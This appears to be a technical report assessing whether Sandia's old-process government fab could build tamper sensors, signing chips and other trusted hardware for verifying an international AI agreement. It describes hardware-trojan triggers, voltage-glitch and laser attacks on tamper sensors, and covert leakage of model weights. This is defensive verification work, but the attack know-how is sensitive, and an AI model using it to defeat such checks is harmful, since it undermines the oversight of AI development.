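A chip made on an old process still can't read the link itself. A 400-gigabit link usually carries its data in four lanes of 100 gigabits a second or eight lanes of 50. To read a lane, a chip needs a serialiser-deserialiser, or SerDes, a circuit that converts a fast stream of bits into many slower ones and back. Aeroflex lists a SerDes only at 90 nm, and it runs at 10 gigabits a second, a fifth of the speed of a 50-gigabit lane.

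CMOS7 has slower connections that send each signal over a pair of wires. Eiger has eight pairs in each direction. If each pair carried 0.6 gigabits a second, a plausible rate for this type of connection, the chip could handle 4.8 gigabits a second each way, or about 1% of the link. Passing all of the link's traffic through the chip would take about 2,700 contacts, but Aeroflex gives about 425 for a 350 nm chip.

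MESA's silicon photonics line makes detectors that turn light into electrical signals, but the logic behind the detector would still have to read 50 billion or more bits a second. Another chip could split the link into slow lanes first, but anyone who compromised that chip could alter the data before the trusted chip received it.

### A tamper sensor

An old process may suit a tamper sensor better than a new one. Sandia National Laboratories' *Complementary Metal-Oxide Semiconductor (CMOS) 7 Radiation-Hardened Technology* (2023) explains that 350 nm transistors match one another more closely than smaller ones, leak less current and handle a wider range of signals. These properties help a circuit detect a small change in a wire's resistance.

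Most of the parts already exist in Whistler, a ViArray chip for mixed analog and digital work. It has eight converters that turn voltages into numbers, nine switches with 32 channels each, 64 comparators (circuits that detect when a voltage crosses a threshold), two temperature sensors and four power supply monitors. One switch could connect each of the 32 planned sensor channels to a converter in turn, for a total of 32,000 readings a second. The sensor would need 30,000 gates, less than a quarter of Whistler's 138,000.

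Standby power needs more care. The specification allowed the device to draw 10 microamperes from a battery when outside power fails, which is 33 microwatts at CMOS7's 3.3 volts. Running all 30,000 gates at even 1 MHz would draw 4.5 milliwatts, about 136 times that limit.

The chip would therefore have to switch off most of its circuits. If only 2,000 gates stayed on and ran at 32 kilohertz, the frequency of a watch crystal, they would draw about 10 microwatts. That would leave 23 microwatts for a few comparators, which would turn on the rest of the chip when a reading moved out of range. Sandia National Laboratories' *Fabrication, Testing and Validation Capabilities* lists four separately powered sections on Whistler, so the chip already supports this. Its existing comparators might draw too much current, so engineers would need to measure how much they use.

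Holding the key takes almost no power. *A Radiation Hardened Nano-power 8Mb SRAM in 130nm CMOS* (Lysinger, Jacquet and colleagues) describes a memory chip that draws less than 0.6 microamperes in standby while holding 8 megabits, and a 256-bit key needs a tiny fraction of that capacity. If battery life were still too short, the device could use MIT Lincoln Laboratory's 90 nm process, which is designed for very low power.

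The chip should erase the key by overwriting it, because memory cells can keep their contents for a while after the power is cut, especially when an attacker has chilled them. A single "clear" signal could reset all 256 bits in well under a microsecond, even at 350 nm. The chip should also move or invert the key regularly during normal use, since a bit that stays the same for years can leave a lasting trace in its memory cell.

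An attacker might disturb the supply voltage to stop the erasure circuit from working. *Logical Maneuvers* (2025) proposes a way to detect such disturbances in spacecraft. Radiation and deliberate voltage glitches change how long signals take to cross a chip, and a time-to-digital converter can measure the change. The simplest converter counts how many gates a signal passes in a fixed time, so it measures in steps of about one gate delay. A 350 nm version would be nearly three times coarser than a 180 nm one, but could still detect large disturbances.

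### What MESA's other production lines could add

MESA also makes micromechanical devices, photonic circuits and multi-chip packages, some of which would improve a tamper sensor. Its *Capabilities Overview* lists inertial sensors, which could detect that someone had moved or drilled an enclosure, and aluminium nitride resonators with frequencies from 32 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. A 32-kilohertz resonator inside the package could drive a clock that the host cannot slow or replace from outside. This would help devices that enforce deadlines for updates.

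Photonics could provide a different kind of barrier. An optical fibre could run through the enclosure wall, with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. Cutting or bending the fibre would change the amount of light that reaches the detector. Splicing a fibre without a measurable loss of light would be much harder for an attacker than bridging a broken wire with another wire.

Packaging may be the most useful addition. Bonding the sensor, clock and signing chip together in one package would keep the wires between them very short and inside the package. Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that placing a trusted processor close to the tamper sensors would make attacks harder.

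Each addition to the device means another process to qualify and another component for the other government to examine. Some of Sandia's devices also do much more than an enclosure needs. Sandia National Laboratories' *FY25 Sandia Labs LDRD Annual Report* (2026) describes a navigation gyroscope with an optical readout in less than a cubic inch, but an enclosure bolted into a rack needs only a simple motion sensor. A sensible first version would use a Whistler chip and a commercial enclosure. Petrie and colleagues noted in 2024 that IBM and Private Machines already sell devices with tamper protection certified at the highest level of the US standard for cryptographic hardware.

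### A slow chip in charge of fast ones

Spacecraft designers have long had a similar problem, because their most reliable processors are slow. *CSP A Multifaceted Hybrid Architecture for Space Computing* describes a design in which simpler hardened chips monitor and manage the commercial chips that process the data. A verification device could combine chips in the same way, with a trusted government chip managing fast commercial ones.

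Sandia's clearest example is the Secure Efficient Extreme Environment Computing (SEEEC) project. McCormick gives its budget as $9 million over three years, with about 30 staff. The design puts a "trusted master processor" made in CMOS8 beside faster chips made with commercial technology, including a radar processor and a machine-learning accelerator. The master processor is made in a government fab and is radiation-resistant because of the manufacturing process, while the faster chips rely on protective circuit design.

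The chips in SEEEC are chiplets, small separate chips that work together in one package. Workers join them by pressing gold contacts together under heat. Each chiplet can be made with the process that suits it best, so a 180 nm processor can sit a fraction of a millimetre from a much newer chip. It is unclear whether the project produced a complete working package.

Sandia National Laboratories has continued to work on the idea. Its October 2022 patent application, *Heterogeneous radiation-hardened computing system*, describes a hardened processor that hands demanding tasks to a second processor but keeps control of critical operations. The hardened processor first checks that the second processor is operating normally, then tests whether the results are acceptable.

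Sandia has also flight-tested a similar pairing. According to its recent summary, the navigation system combined a state-of-the-art system-on-chip with a radiation-hardened processor. The team used live GPS and motion data to measure how uncertain the aircraft's position became during disruptions. Sandia calls the system "circumvent-and-recover". Such systems usually shut down vulnerable electronics during a burst of radiation, then restart them from information kept by the hardened part. The test is evidence that the hybrid can be engineered, but it did not involve a fast chip that someone had deliberately corrupted.

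The fast chips still come from commercial fabs. In a related project, Sandia and its university partners planned to put analog computing elements on top of chips made by TSMC, aiming for 100 times the performance per watt, according to ASU News' *Powering up computing capacity* (2022). Sandia's 2025 annual research report describes what appears to be the same project, now called RAD-EDGE, and credits it with more than $20 million in follow-on funding, some of it for space-ready prototypes.

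#### How a slow chip can check a fast one

Feinberg and colleagues propose two ways for a slow processor to keep up with a faster one it is checking. The first divides a program so that the slow processor only has to verify results. The second checks every instruction. In their example of the second, a 1 GHz processor runs ahead and sends each instruction's inputs and result to a hardened checker running at 200 MHz. Because the checker already has the inputs, it doesn't have to wait for one instruction to finish before starting the next, so it can test many at once. It would need to test at least five instructions in each of its own cycles to keep up with a 1 GHz processor that completes one per cycle.

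Checking every instruction requires changes inside the fast processor, so nobody could add it to an existing accelerator. Verifying selected results is more practical. AI models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 checks a product without repeating the multiplication. The checker multiplies each matrix by a secret random list of numbers and compares the answers. For two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, this takes about 1/2,700 as much arithmetic as multiplying them again.

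Moving the data is the bottleneck. The two inputs and their product would occupy about 400 megabytes if the inputs used one byte per number and the product four. A chip that receives 10 megabytes a second would need 40 seconds to take them in, while an H100 could do the multiplication in under a millisecond. The slow chip could check only a tiny random sample of the accelerator's calculations. A correct result would show that the accelerator did that calculation properly, but not that it did nothing else.

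#### A hybrid for the 400-gigabit link

For the network link, the slow chip could compare hashes from several fast chips. An optical splitter would send a copy of the traffic to three commercial chips from different manufacturers, and each would hash it independently. At one 32-byte hash per megabyte of traffic, each fast chip would produce 1.6 megabytes of hashes a second, so the slow chip would receive 4.8 megabytes a second. It would accept any hash that at least two of the chips produced and sign a combined record.

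Petrie and colleagues proposed the same kind of two-out-of-three vote among trusted processors in 2024. They also considered requiring several processors to agree unanimously, but warned that a single compromised one could then sabotage the accelerator. Voting avoids this unless an attacker controls two of the three.

The slow CMOS7 chip could also block the link without reading its traffic. MESA's photonics line makes optical switches, which redirect light regardless of how much data it carries. The chip could use one to cut a 400-gigabit fibre link if the fast chips reported a violation or stopped responding, but it could not block individual messages. The copper cables inside racks would need a different switch.

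### What to keep away from the fast chips

SEEEC and similar systems are designed mainly for accidental faults. Radiation strikes at random, so a processor that gives the right answer a thousand times will probably do so again. But a chip with a hardware trojan could work correctly until it received a signal, then give a false answer chosen to pass the check. A verification device therefore needs stricter limits on what the fast chips control.

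The signing key should exist only in the slow chip. If a fast chip held it, an attacker who compromised that chip could validly sign any statement. The slow chip should also generate the random numbers that decide which results to check, and should not reveal its choice until the fast chip has committed to its results. Otherwise, a compromised fast chip could compute the sampled results correctly and falsify the rest.

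The device should not rely on one fast chip for all its information about the traffic. The slow chip should also hold the clocks and signature counters and approve updates, because whoever controls these functions can replay an old statement or restore flawed firmware. It needs its own tamper sensor and voltage monitor, since a fast chip in the same package might otherwise disturb its power supply.

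A fast chip could also leak the host's model weights by disguising them as hashes. At 1.6 megabytes a second, it could leak about 140 gigabytes a day. The fast chips should therefore connect to the outside only through the slow chip. If the slow chip released only one combined 32-byte hash a minute, the total output would be about 46 kilobytes a day, and two fast chips would have to collude to control its contents.

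Putting the chips in one package makes it harder to interfere with the connections between them. A Sandia National Laboratories presentation lists a related research idea, SHIELD, which would package a small trusted chip with another component to authenticate that component. Attaching such a chip to an AI accelerator would require help from the accelerator's maker. Packaging it with commercial network chips would be easier to arrange.

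### Radiation hardening in a data centre

Radiation hardening does little for a chip in normal operation in a data centre. Cosmic rays rarely cause errors at ground level. Assuming roughly 1,000 flipped bits per billion hours in each megabit of ordinary memory, a signing chip with 128 kilobytes would have one error about every 114 years. Across 100,000 chips, there would be two or three errors a day, but standard error-correcting circuits can fix them at much lower cost than a hardened process.

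Radiation hardening may help more against attackers. Lasers and X-rays can flip bits much as natural radiation does, and an attacker might use them to disable a tamper sensor before opening the case. A hardened sensor is more likely to keep working long enough for the device to erase its key. But hardening does not prevent voltage glitches or physical probing, and a strong enough, well-aimed laser may still succeed. An ordinary chip can include sensors for light and radiation, so hardening is an optional extra defence.

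Radiation hardening could be a drawback for an international agreement. Sandia gives CMOS7's detailed radiation performance figures only to "qualified" enquirers. The United States restricts exports of highly radiation-hardened electronics because they are useful in weapons and military satellites. It might be unwilling to put thousands of such chips in Chinese data centres, where engineers could remove and study them. SkyWater markets its 90 nm hardened process partly on the option to leave out features that would bring a chip under US arms export rules. An unhardened process would avoid more of the problem.

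A buyer who wants a radiation-hardened chip does not have to accept a 350 nm process. BAE Systems (2026) announced in June that its Endura processor had worked in both natural space radiation and severe "strategic" environments. The chip uses a 45 nm process based on a commercial GlobalFoundries platform, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems Endura SoC combines radiation tolerance and high-performance space processing*. This result weakens Sandia's argument that smaller nodes are unproven at the relevant radiation levels, although BAE may have tested at different levels from those required for a warhead. For AI verification, the main reasons to use Sandia's old process are government control and, perhaps, the relative ease of inspecting large circuits.

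### A verdict for each device

The trusted gate, which checks sampled traffic, is similar to the signing chip. Its 100,000 logic gates fit easily at 350 nm, but its planned 128 kilobytes of memory do not. The device can hash data as it arrives, so Eiger's 46 kilobytes should be enough.

A network tap on a 100-gigabit link is a borderline case at 90 nm. Hashing would take only 32 circuits. An older version of the 100-gigabit standard uses ten lanes of about 10 gigabits a second, which a 90 nm SerDes might be able to read. Most newer equipment uses fewer, faster lanes, so the host would need adapters.

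The flexHEG processor must also recheck calculations at about 10 trillion operations a second. If each multiply-add circuit needs 1,000 gates, this would take 50 million gates at 350 nm, more than 30 times Aeroflex's limit. At 90 nm it would take about 12.5 million gates and 35 watts, which is feasible in theory, but the chip still could not keep up with the accelerator's traffic.

| Device | 350 nm | 180 nm | 90 nm | Best approach |
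|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes | 350 nm, starting from Whistler |
| Signing chip | Yes, with about 20 KB of memory | Yes | Yes | 350 nm for a prototype; 180 nm or below for more memory |
| Trusted gate | Yes, with less memory | Yes | Yes | Same chip as the signing device, if possible |
| Network tap, 100 Gb/s | No | No | Possibly, with older lanes | Commercial chips under a slow trusted one |
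| Interlock, 400 Gb/s | No | No | No | Commercial chips and an optical switch under a slow trusted one |
| FlexHEG processor | No | No | Calculations only | A modern process, with a slow chip holding the keys |

The three devices that work at 350 nm overlap so much that one chip might serve as all three. Eiger has more logic and memory, but Whistler has the analog circuits that a tamper sensor needs. Whistler's 138,000 gates and 23 kilobytes of working memory would be just enough for the 100,000-gate signing design and a 30,000-gate sensor, but its 24 kilobytes of fixed memory would not hold the planned 32-kilobyte program. Engineers would have to cut the program by at least a quarter or put two chips in one package.

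## Convincing another government that the chip is sound

It is much harder to show a rival government that a chip has no hidden functions than to show that it works. Sandia National Laboratories starts at a disadvantage because it has already used its 350 nm process to build a secure processor for nuclear command and control that meets NSA requirements. The US government could take this as proof of competence, but the Chinese government would see a chipmaker that works to the standards of an American intelligence agency.

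Arms control researchers have faced the same problem since the early 1990s, with instruments meant to check nuclear warheads without revealing their design. Brotz explains in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that the host must be confident that a device is safe and will not leak secrets, which specialists call certification. The inspecting party needs authentication, meaning confidence that the device's results are true. Both want evidence that the device performs every agreed function and no others.

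### What a hardware trojan does

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip. It often has a trigger, such as a date or a rare input, and a payload, the harm it does once triggered. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) lists false results, reduced reliability and secret channels for leaking data among the possible effects. In a verification chip, a trojan planted for the host could sign false records or stop a tamper sensor from erasing the chip's key. A trojan planted for the inspecting party could leak the host's data.

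Ordinary testing is a poor defence against a hidden trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester that tries 50 million numbers a second would need about 11,700 years to try them all. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) warns that performance tests will not find such "hidden switches".

The change to the circuit can also be tiny. Dorschel and colleagues laid out a small processor in two commercial processes and simulated it. Swapping three logic cells (the standard building blocks of a digital chip) at 65 nm, or two at 28 nm, gave every program the highest level of access. A software update cannot remove such a trojan.

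### Publishing the design

The two governments could begin by sharing the whole design, from the circuit description to the final layout. Brotz proposes checking it in stages. Engineers first compare the circuit description with a list of functions that both sides have agreed on, then the network of logic gates with the circuit description, then the layout with the network of gates. Each stage that passes becomes the reference for the next.

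Some of these comparisons are exact, because two copies of a file either match or don't. Comparing a circuit with a written list of functions takes more judgement, and Brotz expects it to leave some doubt. Researchers could measure that doubt by giving the checkers secretly modified designs and counting how many they catch.

It is easier to convince another government that a chip is sound if the chip is small and custom-made. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) compares types of chip by cost and by "extraneous functionality", meaning functions that the treaty does not need. A custom chip can leave out nearly all of these, unlike a general-purpose processor. Baker and colleagues note that the software for laying out a modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores and may produce a different layout each time. Engineers could lay out a signing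 chip with only 100,000 gates on ordinary computers, and might be able to prove mathematically that most of its logic matches the specification.

The fab's own logic cells and memory blocks are harder to share. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) would ban "black boxes", meaning any part of a device that one side does not fully understand. Under that rule, Sandia would have to disclose the layout of every cell and block in the chip. US officials might refuse, because Sandia's weapons chips probably use many of the same ones. A process with a published design kit, such as IHP's in Germany, would largely avoid this problem.

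Careful design can make a trojan harder to add, but probably not impossible. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7 nm process against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts kept some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. The inspecting party also needs evidence about the chips the fab delivers, because a published design describes only the chip the fab is supposed to make.

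### Destroying some chips and installing others

MacArthur and colleagues suggest random selection for warhead instruments, and the same procedure could work for chips. The host first checks a batch of supposedly identical chips. The inspecting party then chooses at random which ones to install and which to take home and cut apart, so nobody at the fab can know in advance which chips will be inspected.

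The formula for sampling traffic records also works for chips, once it allows for imperfect inspection. If inspecting a bad chip has a chance *d* of exposing the fault, inspecting *n* chips has a chance 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n* of catching at least one bad chip, where *p* is again the bad fraction. If 500 chips in a delivery of 10,000 are bad and inspection always exposes the fault, destructively inspecting 60 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 50 are bad, the chance falls to 26%.

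The formula assumes that each examination is an independent chance to find the fault. But copies of the same trojan look alike, so a method that misses it in one chip will probably miss it in the others. Inspectors may therefore gain more by examining a few chips with several methods than by examining many chips with one method.

Fabs normally use the same masks for every wafer, so a trojan drawn into the masks would appear on all of them, and one thorough inspection could find it. To corrupt only some of the chips, the fab would have to process certain wafers differently, for example with a second set of masks. Inspectors could counter this by numbering the wafers before the fab saws them up and taking at least one chip from each. If the 10,000 chips came from 50 wafers, 50 samples would be enough to cover every wafer. If inspectors instead picked 50 chips at random, they would have only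 a 64% chance of including one from any given wafer.

Sampling protects the inspecting party much better than the host. To hide a large training run, a state would probably need bad devices on thousands of accelerators, and a modest sample would likely expose them. A spy, however, may need only one chip that leaks data in the right place. If one chip in 10,000 is bad, destroying 60 to inspect them gives a 0.6% chance of finding it. The host therefore also has to control what the installed chips can send out.

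Someone must guard the chips between selection and installation. Brotz treats a device as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, even if another company made it. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection and the guarding it requires can become cumbersome and expensive. After installation, the inspecting party could visit at short notice, name a random sample of chips by serial number and check them for tampering, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests for AI chips. But inspectors probably could not take those chips away for laboratory testing. Tolk notes that a device can no longer be randomly selected for such testing once it has measured something sensitive, and a host would be just as reluctant to release a chip that had handled its model data.

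### Comparing finished chips with the design

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested how well inspectors can find changes in real chips, using four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm and the design files for each. A "red team" could not alter the finished chips, so it changed the design files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). It created ten mismatches per chip at random positions. Six looked as if someone had replaced one logic cell with another, and four as if someone had put a logic cell where the design had only filler.

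A "blue team" then searched for the mismatches without knowing where they were. It milled and etched the silicon off the back of each chip and photographed the lowest circuit layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software compared every cell in the images with the design file. The table gives the results that Puschner and colleagues reported.

| Node | Cells on the chip | Changes found | Changes missed | False alarms | Imaging time |
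|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 3 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found every added cell and missed only three replaced cells, all on the 28 nm chip. The 90 nm chip had far more false alarms than the 65 nm chip, so false alarms did not rise steadily as features shrank. Dust or debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms across all four chips. A person would have to check each alarm, but even 360 would be manageable.

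Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to find out whether better images would solve the problem. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, which show up as bright dots. Their software found all 40 original changes but produced more false alarms at 65 nm.

They also found that some cells with different functions have the same pattern of vias, so sharper pictures of the same kind may not distinguish them. The 28 nm chip's cell library had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none that matched perfectly. Random changes rarely involve such a pair, but a skilled attacker would look for one. Designers can identify these pairs in advance and avoid using them, with little effect on area or speed. Engineers would need to do this for CMOS7 before laying out a verification chip.

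Both studies consider tampering at the fab, but they look only for swapped or added standard cells. A fab also controls the doping, the impurities that determine how each part of the silicon conducts. Cankaya points to research on trojans that change only the doping and are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Some microscope techniques can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to apply to a whole chip. They see no practical defence against an attacker who can do anything inside the fab. A weapons fab is closer to that case than most commercial fabs, because its government could order the staff to cooperate and keep the tampering secret.

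Imaging takes a long time, though less at an old node. The 90 nm chip took about 16 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, the 60-square-millimetre signing chip would take about 40 days. But features at 350 nm are nearly four times as wide, so each picture could cover about 15 times the area, which would cut the time to around 65 hours. Imaging sixty chips would then take more than five months with one microscope, or about a month with five. These figures cover only the lowest layer. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by photographing different layers on different copies of the chip, which uses more chips.

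### How much an old process helps

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser proposed avoiding new processors altogether. Their instrument measures the gamma radiation from a warhead, compares it with that of a reference warhead, and reports only whether the two match. It runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. The computer's 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors and uses an 8-micrometre process, with features about 23 times as wide as those of a 350 nm process.

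The tests used small radioactive sources in place of warheads. Each measurement took two to three minutes, and the instrument clearly distinguished 150 measurements of the reference source from 150 of a slightly different one.

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such old hardware. It has so little computing power that a useful trojan or software backdoor would be extremely difficult to hide, and a manufacturer more than 40 years ago could hardly have planned to defeat an instrument that nobody had yet designed. Enthusiasts have since photographed the 6502 and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so engineers understand it unusually well.

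The age argument does not apply to a new chip from an old fab. If Sandia made a signing chip in 2027 on a 1990s process, its staff would know what the chip was for. The simplicity argument applies only in part, because the signing chip would have more than a million transistors including its memory, roughly 300 times as many as the 6502.

A real vintage processor could do some of the signing chip's work. If a 6502 running at 1 MHz needed 100,000 clock cycles per hash, one of the signatures proposed for the chip would take about 12 minutes, fast enough to sign once an hour. But hashing 64 megabytes of firmware at start-up would take more than a day, and the 6502 has no protected place to keep a key. Factories also still make the 6502, so somebody could pass off a new chip as an old one. Kütt and Glaser suggest checking parts with X-ray microscopes or confirming their age.

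Another advantage of commercial parts, old or new, is that the parties can buy them anonymously, which they can't do with a custom chip from a weapons laboratory like Sandia. Tolk recommends such "blind buys" so that an adversary can't prepare special parts for the buyers.

An old node makes inspection cheaper because larger features need fewer pictures and less expensive microscopes. It might also let inspectors examine the chips they install as well as the ones they destroy. According to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray imaging of modern chips currently needs a particle accelerator as its source, and other non-destructive methods may not show enough detail. Inspectors would need less detail at 350 nm, so non-destructive methods might work. A trial on spare CMOS7 chips would show whether they do.

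The evidence that larger process nodes make tampering easier to detect is weaker. Puschner and colleagues found every change at 40 nm and above, so their results give no reason to expect that 350 nm would be safer than 90 nm. A trojan in the doping could go undetected at any node. A rival would probably find it easier to trust a 130 nm chip from a fab with a published design kit than a 350 nm chip from a fab that keeps its process secret.

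Sandia's part-finished ViArray chips all share the same lower layers, so inspectors could study these layers once and compare later chips with the first set of images. However, the proposed signing chip would leave most of Eiger's 276,000 gates unused, and a hidden circuit could use them. Inspectors would also have to photograph the wiring layers, because the vias that determine a ViArray chip's function lie among them and would not appear in pictures of the lowest layer.

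### Foreign inspectors in a weapons fab

Monitoring production could reveal some tampering that microscopes miss. Baker and colleagues list oversight of manufacturing as an alternative or an addition to cutting up finished chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also considers monitoring fabs, mainly to track AI chips from production onward. For a verification chip, inspectors could compare the masks with the agreed layout and seal them between uses. They could also send blank test wafers through the doping machines alongside the real ones and measure the result, which would help detect a trojan that changes only the doping.

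MacArthur and colleagues favour full joint development, in which both governments would design the device together, share as much of the manufacturing and testing as possible, and each keep an identical reference copy. They report that an earlier project, AVNG, demonstrated part of this approach. But inspectors cannot see what happens inside every machine during more than 600 processing steps.

US law makes such visits to Sandia very difficult. Ambrose (2024) reported that a defence bill would bar citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, including Sandia, from 15 April 2025, and the ban became law. The energy secretary can waive it for an individual, but the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* requires the secretary to certify to Congress, at least 30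 days before the visit, that it serves US national security and that the visitor will learn no classified or restricted data. Under the Department of Energy's March 2026 order on foreign visitors (DOE, 2026), the ban is an "absolute prohibition" that officials must apply before they consider anything else about a request.

Sandia would struggle to promise that visitors would learn nothing classified, because every silicon weapons chip passes through the same two photolithography machines that a verification chip would use. Staff could remove the weapons wafers and cover sensitive equipment before each visit. Arms inspectors accepted similar limits under the New START treaty, which let the host cover warheads before inspectors counted them. But following one batch of chips for 26 weeks would repeatedly interrupt weapons work. A later energy secretary could also refuse to renew the waivers.

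Occasional visits are more realistic. Inspectors could see the masks, seal the containers that hold wafers between steps, and return when the chips were finished. They would have to rely on the seals for long periods between visits. If an agreement needs continuous supervision, a commercial fab or a civilian research institute would be a better place for it. China would probably be just as reluctant to open its own military fabs.

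### Separate chips for each side

Parallel production avoids much of this difficulty, because each government makes its own chip and relies only on it. In an American data centre under Chinese inspection, a Chinese chip would hash and sign the records that Beijing relies on. An American chip beside it would calculate the same hashes and confirm that the Chinese chip was sending out nothing else. In a Chinese data centre, the two chips would swap roles. Beijing would no longer need to trust a Sandia chip's reports, although it would still worry about what the chip might leak.

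Both sides would still have to inspect the parts that carry data between the chips. Cankaya's design limits these to simple optical components, such as glass splitters and one-way links, which contain no logic that could hide a trojan. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) suggests a similar approach for radiation detectors. Different countries could build separate modules, and data would pass through them in only one direction, making it harder for a later module to activate a hidden switch in an earlier one.

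The host's main fear is that the inspecting party's chip will leak secrets. Tolk's safeguards for the host include testing for radio signals, sound and unexpected signals on cables, and letting only trusted staff handle the device alone. A chip could also hide a message in the timing or brightness of the light it sends down a fibre. Cankaya would have the host's equipment convert each signal to electrical form and resend it as new light, at times the host chooses. A splitter would return a copy to the inspecting party's chip so it could confirm that the host had not changed the content.

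The inspecting party's chip could still leak a little information through deliberate wrong answers, because each resulting disagreement would convey one bit. At one wrong answer a day, it would take about 22 billion years to leak a trillion 8-bit model weights, but less than nine months to leak a 256-bit encryption key. The host should therefore keep its keys away from the chip, and the two sides should agree on how many faults they will tolerate before investigating.

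Accidental faults are also a problem, because when two chips give different results, the mismatch does not show which one is wrong, or whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray. Cankaya proposes testing the system in advance to learn which errors are normal, and agreeing then on the steps of any investigation. Baker and colleagues point out that running the same calculation on devices from different suppliers can expose a backdoor, unless all the devices misbehave in the same way.

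Parallel production suits some devices better than others. Two signing chips or two trusted gates can easily hash the same data, and two tamper sensors can share an enclosure, each protecting its own government's key. An interlock is harder to duplicate because it must make a single decision. If both chips must approve the traffic, either government can shut down the accelerator. If one approval is enough, the host can overrule the inspecting party. An agreement between rivals would therefore do better to start with devices that only observe.

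## Estimating how many parts could be made, and how soon

If every device contains one American chip and one Chinese chip, each government must make a chip for every device in both countries, so parallel production does not reduce the load on either fab. Whether Sandia could keep up depends mostly on where the devices are installed. Putting one on every AI accelerator shipped in 2026 would take about 15 million chips, while putting one on each network link at the edge of every large site might take only 1,500.

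### How many chips fit on a wafer

A common formula estimates how many whole dies fit on a round wafer:

*N* = π*d*²/(4*S*) − π*d*/√(2*S*)

*d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term allows for dies that the curved edge cuts off, and equals the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die.

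An 8-inch wafer is 200 mm across, so the formula gives about 1,170 dies of 25 mm² (1,257 − 89) or about 270 dies of 100 mm² (314 − 44). The true numbers are a few per cent lower because the saw needs gaps between dies and fabs reserve some space for test circuits.

The table assumes that 70% of dies work and that the fab starts 1,000 wafers a year, the figure Sandia staff gave in 2016. The 60 mm² row is for the signing chip proposed for Sandia's 350 nm process, and the 100 mm² row is for a chip roughly the size of Eiger, the larger of Sandia's part-finished ViArray chips.

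| Die area | Dies per wafer | Working dies a year, whole fab | 25% of the fab | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm² | 1,170 | 820,000 | 200,000 | 82,000 | 41,000 |
| 60 mm² | 470 | 330,000 | 82,000 | 33,000 | 16,000 |
| 100 mm² | 270 | 190,000 | 47,000 | 19,000 | 9,400 |

The table uses one yield for all three die sizes, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−*DS*), where *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area and *S* is the die's area. A process that yields 70% at 100 mm² would yield about 91% at 25 mm². But if the 70% applies to the 25 mm² die, the 100 mm² die would yield only 24%, and the whole fab would make about 65,000 of them a year. A planner should ask Sandia for its defect density before relying on any row of the table.

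Wafer size matters almost as much. A 6-inch wafer holds about 250 dies of 60 mm², so output would fall by nearly half if Sandia still used 6-inch wafers for the chip.

### Why most of the fab is already busy

The silicon fab makes many products in small batches. McCormick listed 44 MESA products in 2020, of which 13 were CMOS7 ASICs. Each design needs its own masks, test programs and paperwork. The silicon fab also makes photonic chips and ion traps for quantum computers, and it processes development wafers for CMOS8.

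Finished wafers must then go through electrical testing, burn-in, reliability evaluation and packaging (Holmes, 2015, *MESA complex starts largest production series in its history*). Burn-in means running chips under stress, usually at high temperature, so that weak ones fail before delivery. An oven with 500 sockets that held each load for a week could process 26,000 chips a year. Processing 820,000 chips in a year would take more than 30 such ovens, and MESA has had little reason to buy that many.

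Weapons chips take priority at the fab. Sandia usually starts making a weapon's chips three to five years before the first weapon is finished, according to GAO. In 2020 it was making chips for the W80-4, a cruise missile warhead, and planned to start production in fiscal 2026 for the W87-1, a missile warhead due in 2030. On that schedule, W87-1 chips would now need the same machines as a verification chip. The W93 submarine warhead and another missile warhead come later.

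In the past, weapons programmes had long gaps between them. According to Holmes, MESA finished the W76-1 warhead wafers in 2009 and did not start its next weapons series until October 2014. It spent part of that time making prototypes for other customers. The current programmes are much closer together, so planners should not expect another five-year gap.

#### A realistic share

Budgets give a rough idea of how much of MESA outside customers normally use. In fiscal 2020, research for agencies such as the Air Force accounted for about 13% of the complex's estimated funding, according to GAO. The Air Force and Navy paid another 6% for chips in the systems that deliver nuclear weapons. Funding is only a rough proxy for wafer starts, but these figures suggest that 5% to 10% of the fab is a reasonable planning range for a verification programme. At 25%, the programme would need nearly twice the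 share that all outside research had in 2020.

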